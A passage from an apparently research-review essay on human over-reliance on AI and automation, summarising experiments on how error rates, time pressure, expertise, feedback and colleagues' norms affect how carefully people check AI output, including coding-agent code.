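People monitored the constant system that missed seven malfunctions in each block no better than the one that missed two, which surprised the researchers. If reliance followed the error rate at all closely, there should have been a clear difference. But only about six people used each system, so the experiment could have detected only a very large difference. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites another experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the work by hand.

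When participants only had to monitor the gauges, they caught failures very efficiently, and reliability made no difference. This fits the attention theories described earlier.

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of error rates with a simulated AI. Online participants looked for a perfect letter T among similar shapes, and the AI drew a box around any shape it identified as a perfect T. The AI was right on 50% to 95% of the images, depending on the group. Participants received no feedback, but the instructions warned that the boxes could be wrong.

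The 208 participants in the main comparison did better overall with a more accurate AI. But the benefit came from the images on which it was right. When it put a box around the wrong shape, people with the 50% AI almost always noticed. People with the 95% AI noticed significantly less often, although they only had to look inside the box. And when the AI overlooked a T, participants were less likely to find it than people in an earlier experiment who had no AI at all and found about 74% of the targets. (The people with AI came from a pool of more reliable workers, so recruitment is unlikely to explain why they did worse.)

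The evidence that rarity itself caused the missed boxes is fairly weak. Each person with the 95% AI saw only two images with that simple error. In a follow-up comparing accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%, people again tended to catch fewer of the simpler errors as accuracy rose, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Matzen and colleagues also asked participants how accurate the AI had been. Of these, 68 chose the correct figure, 98 guessed too low and 42 guessed too high. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites studies in which people also seem to underestimate the accuracy of imperfect machines. Among people who used the 50% AI, those who overestimated its accuracy gave the right answer on 67% of the images where it was wrong, compared with 85% for those who judged its accuracy correctly. So how often people caught errors varied with the error rate they believed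 the AI had, even when the actual rate was the same. Overestimating the AI's accuracy may have made people careless, or they may have missed errors for other reasons and so concluded that there were few.

Another experiment found a similar effect only under some conditions. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, had 193 people choose uncrewed vehicles for 120 missions, with advice from a system that was 65% or 90% reliable. Participants received feedback after every mission. Those with the 90% reliable system trusted it more (3.14 against 2.30 on a five-point scale) and reached correct decisions about three seconds faster. Overall, they were not significantly worse at rejecting wrong advice than those with the 65% reliable system.

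Half the participants also saw how the system had calculated its scores. These participants rejected 76% of the wrong advice from the less reliable system and 65% from the more reliable one. People may stop reading explanations from a system that is usually right, and so miss mistakes that the explanations might have helped them find. The result needs confirmation, because the test of whether the explanations changed the effect of reliability was not significant (p = .12).

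None of these studies is conclusive alone, but research outside automation supports the idea that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In ordinary visual search, people also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found again in 2023.

A more accurate machine can result in fewer undetected errors even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose an agent's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and the reviewer's chance of catching each error falls from 80% to 40%. Undetected errors per 1,000 changes then fall from 20 to 6. At the lower error rate, even a reviewer who caught nothing would let through only 10. The danger is greater when output grows. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI, while better screening halves its error rate.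 Harmful approvals then rise by half.

At the other extreme, people using unreliable automation may do worse than people working unaided. In a synthesis of earlier studies, Wickens and Dixon put the threshold at about 70% to 75% reliability. Matzen and colleagues found some benefit even from very inaccurate AI, so the threshold probably depends on the task and on how easily people can ignore the machine.

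Better machines also make checking harder to motivate. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate. The checking rule implies the same. Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and catches 60% of errors. A reviewer who believes that 10% of changes are wrong will check if they would lose more than about 83 minutes to a missed error. If they believe that 1% are wrong, the loss has to exceed about 833 minutes. An employer would have to make the loss ten times as large to keep the same reviewer checking as much.

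### Experiments without colleagues or careers

Participants in these experiments usually had no colleagues or promotion prospects to consider. In the earlier equation, R = a + bE + cN + dEN, the researchers varied the error rate E and held social pressure N constant. They could therefore estimate b + dN, the effect of errors on reliance at one level of pressure. But they could not estimate c, the direct effect of social pressure, so the experiments don't show that it is weak. They also don't show whether the students who dropped a bad adviser would have done so in an office where everyone else kept using it.

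The effect sizes don't carry over to work either, because any two coding agents on the market are likely to be much closer in accuracy than an adviser that is always wrong and one that is always right.

The use of students and online workers may be a smaller problem, because *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. Automation bias also occurs in teams as well as individuals, so a second reviewer won't necessarily prevent it.

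Laboratory experiments do include one social influence, the researcher's instructions. Parasuraman and colleagues told participants to focus on steering and fuel but also to supervise the automatic system. Participants may have missed some malfunctions because they obeyed the first half of that instruction. In a further experiment by Matzen and colleagues, telling people that images without a T mattered most helped them find Ts that the AI had overlooked. A manager who stresses one kind of mistake might have a similar effect on a programmer, even with the same agent and error rate. Fogliato and colleagues tested small payments instead, giving some participants 36 cents for one kind of correct prediction and 18 cents for the other, and found no effect on their answers or reliance.

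*Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers* (Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti, 2021) directly compares people and machines as partners. Seventy-five people estimated the lengths of visual stimuli on a touch screen, saw a partner's estimate and could then move their own towards it. A third believed their partner was a person in a nearby room, a third a humanoid robot they had just met, and a third a computer. The same algorithm produced all the partners' estimates, and participants received no feedback on their own or their partner's accuracy.

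Participants moved furthest towards the robot's estimates. The difference was largest at the start and shrank as they saw more of their partner's answers, so it probably came from prior beliefs about what robots can do. Zonca and colleagues concluded that reliance on the robot depended on how competent people thought it was, while social norms also influenced how they responded to a human partner. The comparison is suggestive at best, because each group had 25 people and some of the data came from two earlier studies.

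The norms in this experiment govern how a person treats the partner who gives the answer, so their conclusion does not necessarily favour the reliability explanation for machines in general. A programmer may feel no obligation to be polite to a coding agent and still approve its changes quickly because the rest of the team does.

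## Experiments in which people check AI work

In most of the experiments on error rates, people could accept or reject an answer but had few ways to check it. Another group of experiments more closely resembles a programmer reviewing an agent's code. Participants receive work that an AI has apparently finished, along with the means to check it. The researchers know which parts are wrong, so they can measure how many errors people catch, which approval records from real coding work don't show.

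### Why people say they check less

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues began *Looks Fine to Me* by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI: four undergraduates, four graduate students and four professionals. Most of the reasons participants gave for checking less were consistent with the checking rule. One professional wouldn't use AI output directly in high-priority work but accepted it more readily when little was at stake (a low L). A graduate student checked less when short of time (a high c). Another professional checked the AI's work at first but stopped after it had done well for a while (a falling p): "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

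One graduate student said that anyone who doesn't use AI tools will fall behind those who do. This is a reason to adopt AI, but the student didn't say that it led to less checking. The interviewers had no planned question about colleagues, classmates or employers, so the small number of such answers doesn't show that social pressure is weak.

The interviewees also differed in whether they noticed themselves checking less. One called it a problem of discipline, not awareness, while another said they might not realize it when they were really busy. A third started verifying things again only after the AI cited an article that didn't exist. The researchers then planted errors and counted how many of the errors people found, to measure the lapses that nobody noticed.

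### Six tasks with a coding agent

Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each used a coding agent to write six short functions. They had to run automatic checks before handing in their work, and the instructions explained that these checks covered only basic functionality. The agent's code was correct for two of the tasks, passed the checks but contained a defect for another two, and visibly failed the checks for the remaining two. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, reread the requirements and question the agent.

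One function added up a gym member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a nonzero balance. Nine of the 12 participants who had this defect fixed it. Another function merged overlapping class times. The agent's version also merged classes when one started exactly as the other ended, and only one participant in 12 fixed that.

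Overall, participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Success rates on individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, and a company can't infer from it how many errors its own reviewers miss.

More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Some of the beginners' misses may not count as over-reliance in the narrow sense, because the beginners may have lacked the knowledge to find the error. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

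Participants seldom realized they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were hardly more confident when they had fixed the defect.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when the researchers compared ratings from the same person. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. People who generally gave themselves high ratings didn't spend more time or run more tests than others. Researchers who survey workers might therefore learn more by asking when each person checks less than usual than by comparing ratings between people.

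### Where the checks failed

The researchers used participants' messages, tests and edits to trace how far each person got towards finding each silent defect.

| How far the participant got | Silent defects | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 | No |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the example provided | 23 | No |
| Tested a particular requirement, but not one that the defect affected | 5 | No |
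| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 | No |
| Recognized the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 | No |
| Found the defect with a relevant check and fixed it | 26 | Yes |
| Fixed the defect in another way, such as by editing the code directly | 2 | Yes |

Participants did some extra checking in 37 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect. The most common problem was that the check couldn't have revealed the defect. Some people asked the agent to "check" its own code without saying what to look for. In terms of the checking rule, most decided to check but had a low chance of catching the error (q). A team norm of always checking wouldn't have helped them much unless colleagues had also taught them what to test.

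Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing on the tasks where they fixed it (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. But some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so these figures don't show that five more minutes would have led participants to fix the defects they missed.

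### After feedback and after a visible failure

Participants did two rounds of three tasks each, and after the first round they saw how their solutions had fared. They fixed 27.8% of silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. About 91% did some extra checking in each round, but the share who recognized the defect rose from 31% to 54%. The improvement remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks.

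Feedback is a plausible cause of the improvement, since it also changed behaviour when Jones and colleagues assigned it at random. One participant was surprised to have failed a task in the first round, suspected a trap in the questions and checked more thoroughly afterwards. But everybody in this study got feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the agent and the tasks. Average confidence on these tasks barely changed (4.17 before and 4.09 after).

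A visible failure may also have briefly made people more careful. When a task with a silent defect came straight after one with a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects (50%). When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9.1%). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that people check more closely after a failure, and that a single success may be enough to end this.

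That would be worrying if it held at work, where an agent might succeed dozens of times between visible failures. However, the 9.1% comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Participants who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure fixed about 39% of defects. If the effect of a failure simply wore off, the six people should have returned to roughly that level, not fallen far below it. They may have been weaker programmers, or unlucky. The comparison between 39% and 50% is more relevant, and that difference is modest. Even the 39% is not a clean baseline, because everyone in the second round had already seen a visible failure in the first.

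### The cost of correcting an error

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2,784-person annotation experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites on effort. Online workers in the United States saw ten tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI but actually prepared by the researchers. All participants had to say whether each figure was correct, and half also had to enter the right value whenever they judged one incorrect.

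People who had to type a correction flagged fewer figures because the extra effort made them less willing to object. They accepted more wrong figures (more over-reliance) but rejected fewer right ones (less under-reliance). Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors.

In the checking rule, c is the cost of looking for an error. Here, the added cost comes after someone finds one. If k is the cost of correcting an error, catching it saves the reviewer only L − k, and a check is worthwhile when

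p × q × (L − k) > c

The threshold becomes c / (q × (L − k)). With the earlier numbers (q = 0.6, L = 100 minutes and c = 5 minutes), a 10-minute correction raises it only from 0.083 to 0.093. But for a reviewer who would lose just 20 minutes to a missed error, the same correction raises it from 0.42 to 0.83. A small burden therefore matters most to people with little at stake, as was true of these online workers, who faced no obvious penalty for a missed error. It would matter less to a programmer who has to answer for faulty discounts. (The experiment can't show whether participants missed the errors or noticed them and let them pass to avoid typing.)

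Beck and colleagues also varied whether the AI's first three figures were all correct or all wrong. This made no meaningful difference to how workers treated the other seven, which were the same for everyone. The workers received no feedback, so the result fits what Jones and colleagues found among students who received none. The workers may also have judged each figure separately, since they had the table in front of them.

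Half the participants could win a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%. This didn't improve accuracy either, but it was a weak incentive, worth an average of 7.5 pence per eligible participant on top of £1.95 for the task. The result provides little evidence about whether the prospect of a promotion or a damaged reputation would change how carefully someone checks.

As in the coding experiment, participants caught some kinds of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the reporting rules, even though the rules were on the screen.

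### Favourable attitudes and accepted errors

About 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those with more favourable attitudes accepted more wrong figures, while sceptics corrected more and were more accurate overall. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so scepticism may not have caused the better performance. Careful people may both perform better and be more sceptical of AI. Their attitudes could also come from friends or colleagues, in which case some of what looks like a personal trait here would be social influence.

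Scepticism also had an advantage in this experiment because four of the last seven figures were wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 70% of wrong figures and mistakenly rejects 40% of right ones, while an enthusiast catches 60% and rejects 30%. The sceptic would judge about 66% of those seven figures correctly, and the enthusiast about 64%. If only 5% of the AI's figures were wrong, the sceptic would judge about 61% correctly and the enthusiast about 70%. An employer who chose sceptical reviewers because of this experiment could therefore have more good work rejected and get less accurate reviews overall.

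### Pathologists against the clock

Time pressure is hard to separate from norms in surveys because colleagues can create it, but experimenters can impose it directly. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts saw the same images with estimates from a real AI system, which was highly accurate on about half of them. In each session, they judged half the images against a 10-second countdown.

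With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But wrong advice led them to abandon some correct judgements. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for a common genetic test. In 38 of 560 assessments with AI (about 7%), an expert who had been right without the AI followed its advice and got the answer wrong. In another 29, the AI's advice corrected an expert's wrong answer.

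The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. When the expert started out right and the AI was wrong, experts therefore gave way more than 7% of the time. However, some of the 38 may have changed their minds for reasons other than the AI. Pathologists often disagree about these percentages, and one who estimates 27% one day might say 23% two weeks later without any advice. A group that judged the images twice without AI would have shown how often this happens.

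The researchers measured reliance as the share of the gap between an expert's first estimate and the AI's that the expert then closed. An expert who first says 20%, sees the AI say 40% and settles on 30% has moved halfway and scores 0.5. Scores averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. The experts, the AI and the social setting were the same in both conditions, so the increase is good evidence that time pressure alone can slightly raise reliance.

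Experts abandoned correct judgements equally often with and without time pressure (19 times each). Their errors in those cases were larger under the countdown (27.8 percentage points on average, against 19.4), but the cases were so few and varied so much that chance could easily explain the difference. A countdown also differs from the usual pressure in a pathology department, which comes from the number of cases waiting.

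More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, and those who had been more confident in their own estimates relied on it slightly less. Such people may be better at resisting bad advice, but Rosbach and colleagues point out that they may also underuse good advice.

### Experts doing their own work

Experiments with online workers may exaggerate over-reliance. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compares studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations, and reports that nine found evidence of automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias had experts doing work that matched their jobs, and three other studies with such experts found much weaker bias than the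 rest.

Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that people put in less effort when they have no incentive to review the AI's recommendations. This is plausible, but the comparison between experts and online workers includes only seven studies of experts doing realistic work (and a breakdown in the survey that should total nine adds up to ten). Experts also know more, so they are more likely to catch an error when they look. They also have professional standards to meet and reputations to protect. If these make them more careful, the difference between experts and online workers is partly due to norms and careers.

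*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI for diagnosing lung disease from tissue samples. Pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's output in 32 of 5,264 assessments (0.6%), including 12 (0.2%) where the cause was adopting a wrong output. The AI was wrong in only 120 assessments, so pathologists adopted its error, to the patient's potential harm, in 10% of the cases where it made one. That rate is still fairly low, but it is a better measure of over-reliance than 0.2%, which mostly reflects how accurate the AI was.

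Training may protect people against over-reliance without making them better at using correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on the same identification task. Cadets switched to wrong advice 3.9% of the time, and the public 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice, and the cadets' training didn't seem to make them less reluctant to accept correct advice. Cadets differ from the public in many other ways, so training may not explain why they switched to wrong advice less often.

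Experts can also make serious mistakes in realistic work. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced ones, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. These gaps probably overstate the harm compared with having no AI, because correct suggestions may have raised accuracy. Even so, the gap for the very experienced radiologists is too large to conclude that expertise and a familiar task are enough to prevent such mistakes.

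The radiologists received wrong suggestions for 12 of the last 40 mammograms (30%), compared with about 2% of the assessments in the lung trial. Research on rare errors would suggest more misses in the lung trial, but there were fewer. The images and errors probably differed too much for a direct comparison, since some errors are easier to see than others, as with the coding defects.

Teachers also let some errors stand when marking, an ordinary part of their job. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, attributed to either an AI or a person. About 1,300 teachers took part, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. When the score was too harsh, the unfairness left after teachers revised it was 22% larger if they thought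 an AI had given it. When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

The error was the same whatever the label, so its size can't explain the difference. Teachers may have believed that an AI was more likely to be right, as the reliability explanation would suggest. They may also have felt differently about overruling a colleague than about overruling a machine. If so, politeness towards the colleague was not the stronger influence, because they corrected the colleague's harsh scores more.

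### Filmed volunteers and working reviewers

None of the main comparisons in these experiments changed participants' beliefs about their peers or their career expectations. Effort, time pressure and perhaps visible failure still affected how people treated AI output, so those effects don't depend on a change in norms. The effects could be larger or smaller in a workplace.

The coding participants, for instance, wore glasses that recorded what they saw and where they looked, while software recorded their screens and keystrokes. They also knew their solutions would get a result. Being watched may have made them more careful than a programmer who reads code unobserved. But one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to deserve much effort, which would be less true of a programmer whose name goes on a faulty change. It isn't clear which difference matters more.

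In the experiment, participants who saw a failure learned only that the agent had made a mistake. At work, colleagues may see the failure too, and the reviewer who approved the code may be embarrassed or have to explain it to a manager. A reviewer who checks more carefully afterwards could be responding to the agent's error, to the colleagues' reaction or to both.

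## Experiments that tell people what others do

A programmer who hears that most of the team uses a new coding agent learns about the team and perhaps about the agent. To measure the effect of such news, experimenters tell people how many others have used a machine and see whether they use it too. The news changes which tools people choose. It is much less clear whether it changes how carefully they check a tool's output, because most of these experiments end once the person has chosen, or measure only how much they would regret a bad choice.

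### A maze helper and a share-price forecaster

In *Why trust an algorithm?* (Alexander, Blinder and Zak, 2018), participants solved timed mazes for money and could pay for help from an algorithm they knew was imperfect. Information about others' use of the algorithm affected adoption more than information about its accuracy.

The social explanation predicts this result, but the result depends heavily on the figures people see. Suppose one group hears that 90% of earlier participants paid for the help, and another hears that the help is right 60% of the time. The first message is more encouraging even to someone who doesn't care what other people do. If the figures were 55% paying and 99% accuracy, the second message would probably be more encouraging. The study's abstract gives the direction of the effects but not the figures shown, the adoption rates or the number of participants, so it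 can't support a general claim that peers matter more than accuracy.

Alexander and colleagues also used physiological measurements to gauge how hard participants were thinking. People who adopted the algorithm without any information about it engaged little with the maze and did worse. Those who adopted it after learning about others' use were more engaged and did better. So information that makes a tool more popular doesn't necessarily make its users careless. However, participants chose whether to pay for the algorithm, and those who bought it knowing nothing about it may have been less careful to begin with.

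Judek (2024), in *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information*, asked 254 people in an online experiment in November 2022 to forecast ten prices of a share. Everyone learned that an algorithm had come within 10% of the true price in 6 cases out of 10. Half also learned that few earlier participants had used it, and the other half that most had. Each person then decided, once, whether the algorithm's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus.

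Among participants who heard that few others had used the algorithm, 52.0% chose it, compared with 65.4% of those who heard that most had (p = .030). The algorithm's forecasts were off by 8.6% on average, while people who relied on their own forecasts were off by 18.5%.

The evidence is slightly weaker than it appears from the p-value. Women chose the algorithm more often than men in both groups, and judging by the reported percentages, 71 women heard the favourable news and only 57 heard the unfavourable news. Comparing women with women and men with men reduces the difference from 13.4 percentage points to about 11, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p is about .07). The best guess is still an effect of about 11 points.

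Everyone in the experiment was told either a high or a low adoption rate, so the result can't show whether popularity attracted people or unpopularity put them off. The rates came from a pre-survey of 29 people, whom Judek had divided by their affinity for technology. In the more technical half, 35.7% used the algorithm, and in the less technical half, 71.4% did. Overall, about half of the 29 used it without being told any adoption rate, close to the 52% in the group told the low rate. This is weak evidence that the high rate had more effect, but 29 people are far too few to be sure.

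The algorithm's accuracy didn't vary. The result is good evidence that news about other users can affect adoption, but it doesn't show whether that news matters more than accuracy, because a more accurate algorithm might have raised adoption by 5 points or by 40.

### What five colleagues' choices reveal about a tool

Judek's participants could have followed the majority out of conformity, which means doing what others do because they do it, for example to avoid standing out. They could also have followed it by inference, treating the majority's choices as evidence that the tool is good. Bayes' rule, which gives how much evidence should change a belief, shows how strong that evidence can be.

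Suppose a programmer thinks a new agent is equally likely to be good or poor. Each colleague would use a good agent with probability 0.7 and a poor one with probability 0.5. The programmer learns that four of five colleagues use it. If they all made up their own minds, the odds that the agent is good rise from 1 to

(0.7 / 0.5)⁴ × (0.3 / 0.5) ≈ 2.3

which is a probability of about 70%. The four users count in the agent's favour, and the colleague who doesn't use it counts against.

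Now suppose that only one colleague tried the agent and the other three users copied that person. The programmer then has one favourable judgement instead of four, and the probability is only 58%, assuming the fifth colleague had an unrelated reason for not using the agent. If the fifth had tried it and rejected it, the programmer should think the agent slightly more likely to be poor, even though four-fifths of the team uses it.

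| How the colleagues decided | Odds that the agent is good | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All five decided independently, and four chose to use it | 2.30 | 70% |
| One chose to use it, three copied, and the fifth had an unrelated reason not to | 1.40 | 58% |
| One chose to use it, three copied, and the fifth tried it and rejected it | 0.84 | 46% |
| The employer decided who would use it | 1.00 | 50% |

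A programmer who adopts the agent in the first case may not care at all about fitting in. The colleagues' choices have changed the programmer's estimate of the agent's quality, so the programmer is responding to presumed accuracy as well as to a social signal. Someone who is equally impressed in all four cases is either conforming or counting the same judgement several times.

The example also assumes that colleagues can tell a good agent from a poor one, which they often can't. Without feedback, the students in Jones and colleagues' second experiment followed an always-wrong adviser about as often as an always-right one (89% against 90%). If colleagues distinguish good agents from poor ones no better than that, seeing all five of them use the agent would raise the probability that it is good from 50% to only about 51%. When a team rarely finds out about an agent's mistakes, its unanimous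 use of the agent can give a newcomer little evidence that the agent is good.

Judek's result fits both conformity and inference, even though all participants knew how accurate the algorithm had been. People can't tell from a record of 6 in 10 whether they would do better themselves, and other people's choices are some evidence about that. An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling some participants that a coin toss had determined who used the algorithm before them. Its popularity would then not be evidence of its quality, so any remaining effect would look like conformity.

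Even if people correctly infer that a tool is worth using, they may not be justified in checking it less. An agent that is wrong a fifth of the time can still be worth using if someone reads everything it writes, and the four colleagues may be doing that. A newcomer who sees them use the agent but doesn't see them read its code could wrongly conclude that the code doesn't need checking.

### Regret after an unusual choice

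People may also follow others to protect themselves from regret. According to norm theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986, a bad outcome hurts more when it follows an unusual decision, because it is easy to imagine having done the usual thing. Most people expect a driver robbed by a hitchhiker to feel more regret if the driver doesn't normally pick up hitchhikers.

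*Three Essays on Norms* (Bogard, 2022) describes five experiments, run with Suzanne Shu, that applied this theory to algorithms. In the first, 1,168 people read about Smith, a patient who needed a blood test. Depending on the version, either a computer or a doctor nearly always analysed such tests. Smith chose one of the two, the result was wrong, and participants rated from 0 to 6 how much Smith would regret the choice.

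Participants expected 1.14 points more regret from choosing the unusual procedure and 0.58 points more from choosing the algorithm. When doctors usually did the analysis, they expected 1.72 points more regret over the algorithm than over the doctor, but when algorithms usually did it, they expected 0.55 points less. Bogard and Shu argue that much of what Dietvorst and colleagues called algorithm aversion, people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it err, is an aversion to unusual ways of making a decision. For instance, people normally expect admissions officers to forecast how well MBA students will do.

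The first experiment has a serious flaw, though. Participants read that the usual procedure was 99% accurate but got no figure for the alternative. Smith had therefore passed up a nearly perfect test for one of unknown quality, which is a good reason for regret whatever other patients do. Bogard acknowledges that a norm may signal accuracy, and the fourth experiment was partly meant to address this. Instead of being told how normal it was to navigate by Google Maps, 390 participants rated this themselves. Those who thought it more normal were also more willing to use the app. But anyone who finds the app accurate will probably use it and assume that others do too, so measuring the norm still doesn't separate its effect from that of perceived accuracy.

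All the participants in that experiment had just read about two travellers who missed their flights, one because of a taxi driver's suggested route and the other because of Google Maps. Afterwards, 72.2% preferred Google Maps for their own next trip, compared with 71.4% of a separate group that had read about no failures. Reading one story about a familiar tool failing apparently made no difference, at least alongside an equally bad human failure. Most people have years of experience with such apps, so it would be sensible for them not to react much to one story.

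The fifth experiment is the most convincing, because the 911 participants had money at stake. They saw ten forecasts of baseball players' performance next to the real results. The forecasts were identical for everyone, but half the participants believed a talent scout had made them and half believed an algorithm had. Participants then read either that professional teams mainly relied on scouts or that they mainly relied on algorithms. Finally, they chose whether to tie a small bonus to the scout's or the algorithm's future forecasts. The odds of abandoning the source they had just watched were more than six times as high if they had read that teams mainly relied on the other one.

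Since the track records were identical, they can't explain this effect. But participants had seen only one source's record and had to guess how good the other was. Professional teams lose games and money if they pick the wrong players, so their usual practice is much better evidence of accuracy than the habits of five colleagues. The experiment shows that a norm can have a large effect on a paid choice, but not that people would follow a norm they knew was mistaken.

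### When the AI report disappoints the client

Bogard and Shu's participants mostly judged patients, gamblers and travellers. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) used a workplace scenario in *Would I regret being different?*. They asked 245 people in the United Kingdom to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm who has to write a market analysis and can ask either a senior analyst or an AI tool such as ChatGPT for help. The employee sees what colleagues or a superior usually do, follows or ignores their example, and then receives a complaint from the client about the report. Participants rated their regret on a five-point scale.

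| Usual source of help | Source the employee used | Average regret when colleagues set the norm | Average regret when a superior set the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior analyst | AI tool | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| AI tool | AI tool | 3.82 | 4.01 |
| AI tool | Senior analyst | 3.10 | 3.42 |
| Senior analyst | Senior analyst | 3.13 | 3.28 |

Breaking the norm added 0.25 points of regret on average, and using AI added 0.89. In the blood-test experiment, by contrast, the norm had the larger effect. When the norm was to use AI, choosing AI added less regret, but it still added some.

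The table also shows that the norm affected regret almost entirely among people who had used AI. Their regret was about 0.4 points lower when AI was the usual choice. People who had asked the analyst felt about the same whether or not they were following the norm. So a firm where everybody uses AI may reduce the regret of an employee whose AI-assisted report fails, without making anyone feel much worse for having asked a person.

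Norms had an effect of 1.14 points in the blood-test experiment (19% of the scale's range) but only 0.25 points here (about 6%). The effect may be smaller here because the vignette gave no accuracy figure for either source. If the 99% figure inflated the blood-test result, that would explain some of the gap. It can't easily explain all of it, because Bogard and Shu found an effect of 0.76 points (about 13% of the range) in a betting experiment for which Bogard reports no accuracy figure. Kornowicz and colleagues suggest that differently worded questions and the higher stakes of a medical test could account for the gap.

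Whether colleagues or a superior set the norm made no significant difference (0.16 points, p = .106). This is weak evidence against the idea that people mainly follow the boss because the boss controls their careers, since the superior in the story only used a tool or consulted an analyst. Nobody told participants that the superior approved of AI or would consider their choice when deciding promotions. The researchers deliberately left out injunctive norms to isolate the effect of other people's behaviour.

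Participants also explained in their own words the reasons for the decision and how they would justify it to a manager. They tended to blame technology less than people. When the employee had ignored a norm of using AI and asked the analyst instead, participants often blamed the analyst. Someone who relied on an AI tool has no analyst to blame, which may be part of why using AI led to more regret.

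Regret and blame can affect reliance without changing anyone's opinion of the machine. In the checking rule, they are part of L, the reviewer's loss if an error passes. Suppose the excuse that "everyone here uses the agent" reduces that loss from 100 minutes to 80. With the earlier values for the other terms, the checking threshold rises from 0.083 to 0.104. A reviewer who believes 10% of the agent's changes are wrong would then stop checking.

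This application is speculative, because the vignettes are about regretting the choice of an AI tool, not about failing to check what it produced. In a team where everyone uses the agent and everyone reads its code, a programmer who approved a faulty change without reading it might feel especially bad. The mechanism also works only if imagined regret influences real decisions. In Bogard and Shu's second experiment, people who expected Smith to feel more regret were also more eager to switch to the other procedure themselves. But both answers came from the same hypothetical story, and the researchers didn't vary regret independently.

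### Peers who judge the same case

A colleague can also give an opinion on the output that the programmer is checking. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) studied this kind of influence in *Does More Advice Help?*. They measured whether people accepted wrong answers, so their work is more relevant to over-reliance than the studies of adoption and regret. In their first experiment, 428 online workers decided whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI model suggested an answer for each review and was right on 15. Some participants also saw the answer of a peer who had judged the same review earlier without seeing the AI's suggestion.

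Second opinions made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers and more likely to reject its right ones. These effects largely cancelled out, so overall accuracy didn't change significantly. The researchers' regression implies roughly the following rates for a typical participant and review when the peer usually agreed with the AI.

| What the participant saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
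|---|---|---|
| Only the AI's answer | 87% | 79% |
| A peer who agreed with the AI | 83% | 71% |
| A peer who disagreed with the AI | 67% | 55% |

A peer's disagreement greatly reduced reliance on the AI, but a peer's agreement did not increase it. When the AI was wrong, people were less likely to follow it if a peer had endorsed its answer than if they had seen no peer's opinion. If people were simply conforming, the endorsement would have made them more likely to follow it. Perhaps any second opinion reminded participants that the AI's answer might be wrong.

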